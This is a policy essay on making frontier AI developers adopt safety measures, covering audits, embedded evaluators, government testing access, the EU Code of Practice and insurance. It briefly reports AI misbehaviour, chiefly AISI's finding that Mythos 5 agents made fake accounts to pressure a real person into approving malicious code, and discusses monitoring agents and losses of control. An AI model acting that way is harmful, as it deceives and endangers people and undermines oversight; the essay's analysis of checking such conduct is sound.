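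This is a reason to design rules with reluctant companies in mind. A standard that works only if a company has a large, influential safety team will produce little more than paperwork at companies without one. A simpler duty, such as keeping complete records of what AI agents do, helps even a small safety team, because the team can use the records without first having to persuade the company to keep them.

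Anthropic's current policy, with its separate plans for the company and the industry, shows how one developer sorts measures by what its rivals do.

| Condition | What Anthropic's policy provides for |
|---|---|
| Whatever rivals do | Maintain its present safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, publish risk reports, keep central records of critical AI development work |
| If every rival with a highly capable model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safety, and delay its own development if necessary |
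| If it clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Recommended for the whole industry, with no promise to do it alone | Withstand attackers backed by the most powerful states, and restrain malicious insiders up to the chief executive |

Some of the plans in the top row are firmer than others. For example, central record-keeping is a public goal that Anthropic will grade itself on, not a hard commitment.

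Anthropic's safeguards against helping relatively unskilled users with weapons belong in the top row because the company introduced them on its own, at what it calls reasonable cost. The hundredfold gap between models shows that not every company will adopt a measure just because it's affordable. Incident reporting is also inexpensive, but a company that reports its accidents while its rivals stay silent looks like the most dangerous of them. A law is useful even for these inexpensive measures, because it reaches companies that wouldn't otherwise adopt them and keeps honest companies from looking worse than their rivals.

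Delay is the clearest example of a burden that a company will accept only if its rivals do. Anthropic promises to match careful rivals only if it has strong evidence that all of them with highly capable models are careful, so a single secretive competitor is enough to release it from the promise. Incident reports and reports on internal deployment reduce little risk directly, but they could provide the evidence that lets companies slow down together. Anthropic's policy also includes a smaller promise. If a rival introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though it won't necessarily delay anything.

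No company can currently protect its model weights against the most capable states. The highest security level defined by the research institute RAND is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the world's best hackers. In a passage quoted by Anthropic, RAND calls that level "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from the national security community. A law requiring that level today would in effect ban developers from training the models it covered. Legislators who want a ban should debate it openly. Otherwise, they should require the security that companies can achieve and have government agencies help with the rest.

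A common rule could also make security cheaper. Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers in a credible industry-wide safety regime could plan only for attackers outside it, because they wouldn't have to treat one another as potential thieves.

### Technique, process or result

A legislator who wants better safeguards against misuse could write the rule in three ways. It could require a technique, such as a particular kind of screening program. It could require a process, in which the company assesses the danger, chooses safeguards, records its reasons and has somebody review them. Or it could require a result, for example that expert testers with a budget of $10,000 fail to find a universal jailbreak.

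A rule that requires a specific technique is the easiest kind to check, but it goes out of date. Anthropic's first system used one program to screen what users wrote and another to screen the model's answers. Its researchers later got better results from a single program that reads the two together. A law requiring the first design would have mandated the weaker system and the 23.7 percent extra computing it used. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Rules that require specific techniques therefore suit only basic practices that are unlikely to change, such as having more than one person approve access to model weights.

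Some proposed measures also fail for certain kinds of model. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, including modified copies, which a developer can't do once others have downloaded the weights. CSIS found that none of the newer state bills kept this requirement.

A process adapts better, but a company can follow it without getting safer. Anthropic's early policy required thorough tests every three months. The company once finished three days late and reported this as a failure to meet the letter of its policy, although it said the extra time had improved the tests. An auditor checking only the dates would have marked the company down for that delay. Anthropic later concluded that the schedule had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and changed the interval to six months.

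Results are what the public cares about, and asking for a result leaves the company free to find the cheapest way to achieve it. But someone has to be able to measure the result. This is possible for jailbreaks, where an attack either works or doesn't, but much harder for AI research. Anthropic has revised its definition of "dramatic acceleration" twice since February 2026 and says the threshold has proven difficult to put into practice.

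Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks against an ideal in which a company sets a measurable limit for a dangerous ability and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once the ability passes that limit. Companies are far from being able to do this. A developer that copied the best existing provisions would score 75 percent on how it organises decisions but only 39 percent on how it analyses risk. Companies can adopt good procedures from older industries, but there is not yet a reliable way to measure these dangers.

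Anthropic now prefers a fourth approach, in which a developer has to make a strong argument that its model is safe enough, using whatever evidence supports it. The company dropped its lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid. An argument can address a new danger that no list mentions, but a long and clever argument can still be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers will disagree about what makes an argument good, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which ones are adequate. Without such a body, a developer could meet the requirement with a weak argument.

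The best form of rule therefore depends on what people can measure. Rules for misuse safeguards can already require a result, and testers should keep changing their attacks so that companies can't prepare for a known test. Testing, incident reporting and internal deployment need rules about process for now, and those rules should specify exactly what the company must disclose. Rules for weight security can require a few specific techniques as well as a result, such as withstanding a simulated theft by named kinds of attacker. The numbers in these rules will need regular revision. If better AI tools made attacks ten times cheaper, a safeguard that used to cost $10,000 to break would cost $1,000. A statute should create the duty and let an agency set the figure.

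## Who can check that the measures are carried out?

Anyone can read a company's safety framework, but checking whether its engineers follow it requires access inside the company, like the access examiners have at large banks. A few nonprofits, small firms and two government institutes, CAISI and AISI, have done this work for frontier AI so far, all at the companies' invitation.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a proper audit would use confidential information to check a company's claims and measure its practices against a standard. They concluded that such auditing did not yet exist, apart from a few early examples of its simplest form. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which examine AI models and would probably get more work if audits became common.

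### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor is checking a developer's promise to run monitoring software on every agent it uses internally and to have a person investigate each alarm within a day.

The auditor first needs a standard. The promise to investigate an alarm within a day is a good one because the auditor can check whether somebody did. A promise of "appropriate monitoring" would give the auditor as little to check as the chemical industry's outside auditors had.

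The auditor also needs access to enough of the company's records. If the software raised 5,000 alarms in three months and the staff ignored 2 percent of them, an auditor who examines 100 alarms picked at random has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one that was ignored. With 20 alarms, the chance is 33 percent. But if one research group never connected its agents to the software, those agents raised no alarms, and even checking all 5,000 would miss the problem. The auditor therefore needs a list of agents from another source, such as the records of who used the company's computers.

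Gaps like this happen in practice. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out that data was missing, which a less expert team might not have noticed.

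Records only show how staff responded to past alarms, so the auditor should also test their response. A harmless agent could try something forbidden while the auditor times how long staff take to react. Auditors may still have too much material to read themselves. METR and Redwood had to have AI agents do much of the reading, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the agents' work often lacked key details or was wrong. Future auditors will probably face the same problem, because a developer's agents can write far more than a few people can read.

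Suppose the auditor finds that staff ignored six of the 100 alarms, all over a holiday weekend, and the company calls this a minor lapse. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors, but hearing its objections can also lead the auditor to soften a conclusion. METR and Redwood edited the emphasis and tone of their report after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that some of their judgement calls were influenced by a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

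The company can also try to limit the damage by restricting what the evaluator publishes. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and a developer could treat the number of ignored alarms as confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, and publishing a summary.

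Finally, somebody has to act on the report. This is easy when the remedy takes little time or money. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI combined the flaws with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Delaying a release by two months is a much bigger request, and no current evaluator can order it. Even a compulsory audit, such as the yearly one Illinois will require from 2028, does little if the company can ignore a bad report.

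### How much the auditor has to take on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for describing how thorough an audit was. A high level doesn't mean that the company is safe. A level 4 audit could establish with great confidence that a company is dangerous. The levels work roughly like this:

| Level | How the auditor works | What an outsider could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, mainly about one system | The company's argument holds up if its information is true and complete |
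| 2 | Sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | The company's practices probably match its claims, though it could still hide something |
| 3 | Checks more claims directly, across the company's systems and decisions | Serious errors are unlikely, and hiding one would be difficult |
| 4 | Checks enough to rule out significant deception | The company isn't hiding anything that would change the result |

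Level 1 was the highest level anyone had reached when the proposal came out in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody yet knows how to carry out levels 3 and 4.

One of their examples of level 1 is METR's (2025) review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR received unredacted drafts and, on request, further non-public evidence. It also judged that Anthropic's cuts to the public version were justified on balance, which is useful because ordinary readers can't see what was cut.

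A later review shows how much a level 1 auditor still takes on trust. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative. METR had its own measurements of the model's software skills, but if the 16 employees underestimated the model, an outside reviewer would have had trouble finding out.

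A level 1 audit depends on the honesty of the company being audited, which matters for any agreement to slow down. Anthropic wants strong evidence that its rivals are being careful before it matches them, and a level 1 audit would hardly provide that.

An audit can also go out of date within weeks, since companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to state the assumptions it depends on, and to expire once those assumptions no longer hold. In the alarm example, the report should expire when the company replaces its monitoring software.

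### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have had embedded evaluators, outside assessors who are supposed to have almost as much access as an employee. Dario Amodei promised this for Anthropic on 12 September, and Sam Altman soon did the same for OpenAI. Negotiating the terms was harder, and Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports.

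Anthropic's final terms for METR were generous. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

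Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the company's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says the assessors get far less access than an employee has. They can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the main thing the public would want an auditor to do.

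| Arrangement | Scope | Publication | What the company can hold back | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No approval needed | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture, narrow redactions | No law obliges Anthropic to continue |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports | Confidential details, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | After four months |
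| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in one very large training run | METR controls its findings | Confidential details, anything outside the agreed scope | When the agreed work is done |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models used only internally | Any model, document or researcher it hasn't approved | After six weeks, with a longer study intended for 2027 |
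| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings, as the work progresses | Depends on the agreement | When the agreed work is done |
| CAISI and AISI | Mainly dangerous abilities and safeguards | AISI publishes unfavourable results too | Any model it decides not to submit | When the company stops submitting models |

Small clauses in such agreements can greatly affect what an outside checker can report. Apollo, for example, may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, and the records from that week are missing. If OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's statement, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

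Some of the criticism comes from people in dispute with OpenAI. The parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, which had also recently fired the three safety researchers who object most strongly to the terms. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. The agreements are a reasonable first step, and OpenAI describes them as a first phase, but they don't yet fulfill Altman's promise.

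Even METR's access to Anthropic may be more than six people can use. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Their reports will therefore be better evidence about the problems they examined than evidence that there are no others.

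### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the limits of an invitation

Government testers have more staff and don't need the companies' money, but they too depend on companies inviting them. This worked well for some time. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published their first joint test, which found that jailbreaks could get forbidden answers from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*). OpenAI later gave AISI special versions of its models with some protections removed, and received more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

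AISI has also published results that embarrass a developer. It found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had created fake accounts to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that, in a follow-up, the model attacked just as often when researchers repeatedly told it that its target was real and unconnected with the test.

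IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first, although American organisations had access. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the company as saying that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible. In these statements, Anthropic doesn't explain why it made no exception for AISI, a long-standing government tester.

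The US government may have made the decision. In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). An American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model. On 11 October, Butcher (2026) relayed reports that the White House had reversed the policy (*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

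Mythos 5.1 had some outside testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) cites work by METR, which agreed with the company about how far the model could automate AI research. AISI could also have tested Fable 5.1, the version on general sale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes it as the same model with stronger safeguards, but those safeguards block many of the hacking and biology tasks a tester would want to try.

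Nothing suggests that Anthropic was punishing AISI for its findings on Mythos 5. But AISI had no right to access the model and nobody to appeal to, whether the company or the White House was responsible. A tester in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with both.

### When the company picks and pays

Auditors who depend on their clients' fees are under more direct pressure. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. An auditor that earns much of its income from a few large clients can't easily afford to lose one, and there are only a few large clients in frontier AI.

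METR avoids this by taking no money from AI companies. Its funding comes from donations and public funds, including some from AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but it would hardly welcome a report from Faculty that damaged its partner. Financial independence is one of Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators.

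The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company picks and pays the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team remeasured a random sample of the same chimneys and pipes, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

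The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as legal.

The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another. The average reduction was modest, but most of it came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of punishment by the regulator.

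The finding that auditors shade their results for a paying client probably applies to AI, but the size of the effect doesn't. This is because a second team can measure a chimney's emissions again and show that the first reading was wrong, but it has no similar way to disprove a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer. Repeat checks would work for simpler questions, such as how many alarms the staff ignored.

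Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because there were many plants and auditors. If there were only five developers and four competent auditors, each auditor would soon be assigned to the same company again. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most.

Central payment wouldn't have helped METR and Redwood at OpenAI, where the pressure came from needing future access. An AI version of the Gujarat reform would have to give the assigned auditor a legal right to enter. It would also need a regulator that companies fear, since the threat of punishment is presumably why honest reports led plants to pollute less.

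### Three ways to organise the checking

A government could inspect developers itself, license private auditors, or leave each company to hire its own, as the White House Accord does.

| | Government inspector | Licensed private auditors | Auditors hired by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses them** | The agency | The company or the agency, from an approved list | The company |
| **Who pays** | Taxpayers or a fee on the industry | The company or a common fund | The company |
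| **Entry without an invitation** | Yes, if the law provides for it | Yes, if the law provides for it | No |
| **Likeliest failure** | Too few experts, political interference | Auditors compete by being lenient | The company narrows the task |

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the middle option, which they call regulatory markets. The government decides what result it wants, for example that no amateur can get help with a biological weapon. It licenses private bodies to work out how to achieve and check that result, and every developer must buy the services of one. These bodies compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the result.

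Licensed bodies might also compete by being lenient. If one passes companies in a week and another takes two months, developers will prefer the first, and the government may not notice the difference until something goes wrong. In Gujarat, the regulator had approved the auditors, and most of them still misreported. Licensing is therefore not enough if companies choose their own auditors. Regulatory markets look much better if an agency assigns the auditor and someone regularly repeats part of the auditor's work.

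Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI. They propose a supervisory body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

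AISI and CAISI have both found serious flaws that developers had missed, which is evidence against the first of those doubts. Worries about power are harder to dismiss after the dispute over Mythos 5.1, in which one government apparently decided what another could test. A government could also interfere with private auditors, but it would find it harder to silence several independent organisations than one agency.

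A shortage of qualified auditors affects all three designs. Money isn't the main obstacle, since twenty full-time auditors at each of five developers would cost only $50 million a year, assuming $500,000 per auditor. But good auditors need the same skills that developers are hiring for, and a developer can also buy an entire auditing organisation. Before engaging Goodfire as an assessor, OpenAI reportedly considered acquiring it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

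Protecting trade secrets makes the shortage worse. An evaluator who sees how one company trains its models could carry that knowledge to a rival, so the companies discussed forbidding embedded staff to work at two developers at once. METR instead separates its teams, so that even its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded group is doing. The companies also discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, which would make it hard for engineers to speak frankly. METR has asked for private interviews.

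Some company secrets are relevant to safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, a rival would want to know how it worked, and so would an auditor trying to judge whether anyone could still monitor the model. Anthropic doesn't share details of model architecture with METR by default, though it says it generally tries to share them when the stakes justify it.

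Bank examiners routinely see secrets of this kind, and in the United States they can go to prison for disclosing them. A similar penalty for AI auditors would protect the companies' secrets without letting the companies decide what the auditors may read.

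## What would bring companies to adopt the measures in earnest?

A law can require a developer to let auditors in, but the developer's staff still have to do the safety work, and they can do it well or badly. Suppose two developers accept a duty to monitor their AI agents. The first buys monitoring software, sets it to raise an alarm only in extreme cases, and hands the alarms to a junior employee with other work to do. The second tests the software on its own past failures and stops a profitable project because nobody can explain an alarm. Both can truthfully tell a regulator that they monitor their agents, but only the second has much buy-in.

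### Signs of real effort

A company can easily inflate its safety budget, because much safety work also improves the product. One company can count training a model to follow instructions as safety, while another counts it as product development. A more useful measure is how much computing power and staff time a company devotes to safety work that no customer will notice, and whether it maintains that share in the weeks before a launch. Similarly, the size of a safety team matters less than whether it can block the company's plans and has ever done so.

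Delays are more convincing because they cost money. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and that an Anthropic spokesperson mentioned delays to the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Anthropic's example is notable because it concerns training and not only release, though the public has only the company's word for it. A company that never delays anything isn't necessarily careless, since it may have started its safety work early enough to avoid delays.

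Perhaps the best sign that a company is in earnest is that it reports its own problems before anyone asks. OpenAI had volunteered only about a third of the losses of control that California's attorney general learned about. That is better than nothing, but a company that wanted others to learn from its accidents would have reported more of them.

### Equal duties, familiar practices and a free choice of method

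A careful company usually asks first that its rivals face the same rule. In the earlier payoff table, both companies earn more under a common rule than in a race, so even a company that cares only about profit should accept one. The bargain fails if a serious rival escapes the rule, or if a company thinks that only its rivals will get away with breaking it. California's SB 53 has the first problem, because a well-funded startup with no sales avoids the heaviest duties.

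Companies also accept rules more readily when they already do most of what the rules require. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Compulsory outside evaluation has met particular resistance. New York's legislators dropped it from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, but Illinois kept it.

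A rule based on existing practice requires little change from companies that already follow it and makes less careful rivals catch up. But if legislators copy what most companies do, most companies won't have to change anything. In Stelling and colleagues' scoring of safety frameworks, a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score about three times as high as the median company. A rule based on those provisions would still require only things that some developer has already put in writing, so companies could hardly call it impossible.

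Third, legislators can let companies choose their own methods in return for taking responsibility for the results. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier safety, takes this approach. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill because it would license independent organisations to judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a group supporting the bill, adds that these organisations could improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of any whose work "does not hold up in the field".

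The government would have to repeat some of the verifiers' work, as it must with other licensed auditors, to find the lenient ones before a catastrophe revealed them. It would also need to define "adequate" precisely enough that two verifiers would usually reach the same verdict.

### How the European code won its signatures

The EU's Code of Practice combines these inducements with another, an easier way to prove compliance with the AI Act. The Act states its duties for frontier models in broad terms, and the Code fills in the details. Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. They led working groups that took comments from developers, academics and civil society. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk.

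The drafters argued most heatedly about outside evaluation, according to CSIS. Companies said that requiring it went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The final text kept the requirement but added exceptions. When companies help write the rules they will follow, the rules are usually acceptable to them but protect the public less than the experts' first proposal would have.

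The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. About three weeks later, Euronews (2025) reported that the first 26 signers included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic signed too. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signers, plus xAI, which had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signers may withdraw at any time.

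| Company | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | A workable way to meet EU rules and grow in the region |
| Microsoft | Signed | Wanted to be supportive and welcomed direct contact with the AI Office |
| Mistral | Signed | Had earlier joined a request to delay the AI Act by two years |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Supports AI safety, but called other parts overreach |
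| Meta | Refused | Legal uncertainty, and measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" |

OpenAI's reason and Mistral's request come from The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Microsoft's reason comes from a Reuters interview quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. xAI's complaint comes from TechInformed, which also found no Chinese company among the first signers. Meta gave its reasons in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

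Companies gained several advantages by signing the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signer can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission concentrates on whether it follows the Code. A company that doesn't sign must explain its own methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code measure by measure, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that signs only some chapters loses these advantages for the rest. The AI Office also promised to treat signers as acting in good faith if they couldn't carry out everything right away. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signers could also expect smaller fines.

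An example with invented numbers shows why most of the big developers signed. Suppose following the Code costs a developer €30 million a year, while complying with the Act in its own way costs €20 million in safety work and another €15 million in lawyers, explanations and answers to the AI Office. Signing saves the developer €5 million. Without the Act, it would save €30 million by refusing to sign. The voluntary Code attracts signatures because the Act behind it is mandatory. The US administration made this point as a criticism when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

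The Commission seems to have kept its side of the bargain. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's supervision was very cooperative until it gained enforcement powers in August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information late that month. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Companies that had cooperated on this point did not receive the request.

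The Commission also questioned companies that had signed. Another set of requests, about safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic, both signers, further questions about their safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

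It is much less clear whether the Code has made models safer. In 2026, FAR.AI tested leading models from four companies that had signed the safety chapter. It broke the safeguards on Google's and xAI's models but not on Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Signing is therefore weak evidence of how well a company protects its models. Refusing to sign doesn't prove carelessness either, and Meta, which refused, still has to obey the Act.

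### What a safe harbour buys

The legal protection of a safe harbour can quickly bring reluctant companies into a scheme, because lawyers value certainty. But it can also remove companies' reason to do more than it requires.

Suppose a developer faces a 1 percent chance each year of having to pay $10 billion in damages, an expected cost of $100 million. An extra safeguard that costs $40 million would halve the chance, saving $50 million in expected damages, so the developer would buy it. But if a law protected every company that completed a standard checklist from liability, and the safeguard wasn't on the list, the developer's expected damages would fall to zero once it completed the checklist. It would then have no financial reason to buy the safeguard, and without it the danger to the public would be twice as high.

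This is worst when the checklist consists of documents, because the company then gets immunity for paperwork. Even OpenAI, which would benefit from such protection, rejects "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms in its proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Narrower legal protection can work better. A court could treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care while letting victims show that the company knew of a danger the checklist didn't cover. A law could also lower the penalty for accidents that developers report themselves, provided that victims could still sue. Similarly, American pilots can often avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA, and the authorities learn about mistakes they would otherwise have missed.

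Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for researchers and auditors who look for flaws in good faith and follow established practices. These would protect the people checking a company, rather than the company itself. The public would give up little, and developers can offer the protection in their terms of use without waiting for legislation.

### When insurance makes companies more careful

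Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for its risk every year instead of only after a disaster. The developer would pay premiums and let the insurer inspect it. In return, it would be protected from a ruinous bill, and its premium would be lower if it was careful.

Insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the moral hazard. Those efforts can include inspections, safety research and deductibles (the part of a loss the company pays itself). An insurer can also charge each company according to its risk, refuse to cover a dangerous one, or refuse to pay for grossly negligent conduct.

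Suppose an insurer covers $20 billion of damage. It judges that a careless developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a loss that large, and that a careful one has a 0.5 percent chance. Leaving out expenses and profit, it charges them $200 million and $100 million a year. A careless developer therefore saves money by adopting measures that qualify it for the lower price, as long as they cost less than $100 million a year. If the insurer can't tell the two developers apart, it charges both about $150 million, and the careful developer's measures do nothing to lower its premium.

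A company rich enough to pay $20 billion already bears this risk without insurance, but its founders may underestimate it. If they believe the chance of the accident is 0.1 percent, they put the expected loss at only $20 million. A $200 million premium from an insurer that has inspected the company makes the risk hard to ignore. Trout lists overconfidence among the distortions that insurance could correct in this young industry.

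The table sets out the conditions that separate useful insurance from the other kind, based on Trout's analysis.

| | Insurance tends to reduce harm | Insurance does little, or makes things worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidents covered** | Rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders | Small losses, or faulty products that customers already punish |
| **The company** | Underestimates the risk, or couldn't pay for the damage | Already bears the cost and judges it well |
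| **What the insurer does** | Inspects, sets individual prices, can refuse cover | Encourages box-ticking, or advises companies to hide information |
| **The market** | One specialist covers the few large developers | Rival insurers cut prices to win customers |
| **Who owns the insurer** | The developers together, so each helps to pay for the others' accidents | The insured company alone |

Trout doesn't expect the arrangement on the left to appear without a law. He proposes an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic risks from a few major developers and encourages them to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. The law would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the single company they insure, because a developer that uses one is in effect insuring itself. He thinks the requirement would work best if the developer had to pay for harm whether or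 not it was at fault, or if victims could sue only the developer. A broad requirement with low coverage and few conditions would be worse.

A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, so it could be strict, but it might also become complacent or overcharge. A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have the same difficulty as inspectors like the nuclear operators' would, because the developers are fierce rivals with secrets to protect. Insurers also have few past AI accidents on which to base their prices, though even rough prices could be useful if they came with serious inspections. No insurer could cover damage in the trillions of dollars, so insurance is most promising for accidents of roughly $1 billion to $20 billion, which are large enough to frighten a developer but could still be paid for.

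### Selling to governments

Governments can also require developers to accept an evaluation or audit to be eligible for public contracts. OpenAI proposes that US agencies stop using frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation, and refuse to buy services that depend on unevaluated models for sensitive work. Brundage and colleagues would make audits a condition of purchase, with the strictest terms in areas such as health and defence, and would require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Insurers have been asking regulators for permission to exclude these risks from ordinary policies, so a developer may not know whether it is covered.

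Purchasing rules need no new regulator and can start as soon as agencies rewrite their contracts. Their force depends on how much a company sells to the government, and a developer with few government customers could ignore them. If a developer with $65 billion in yearly revenue made 5 percent of its sales to public agencies, it would have $3.25 billion in sales at stake. But the profit on those sales would probably be well below the $3 billion that cutting corners earned in the earlier example.

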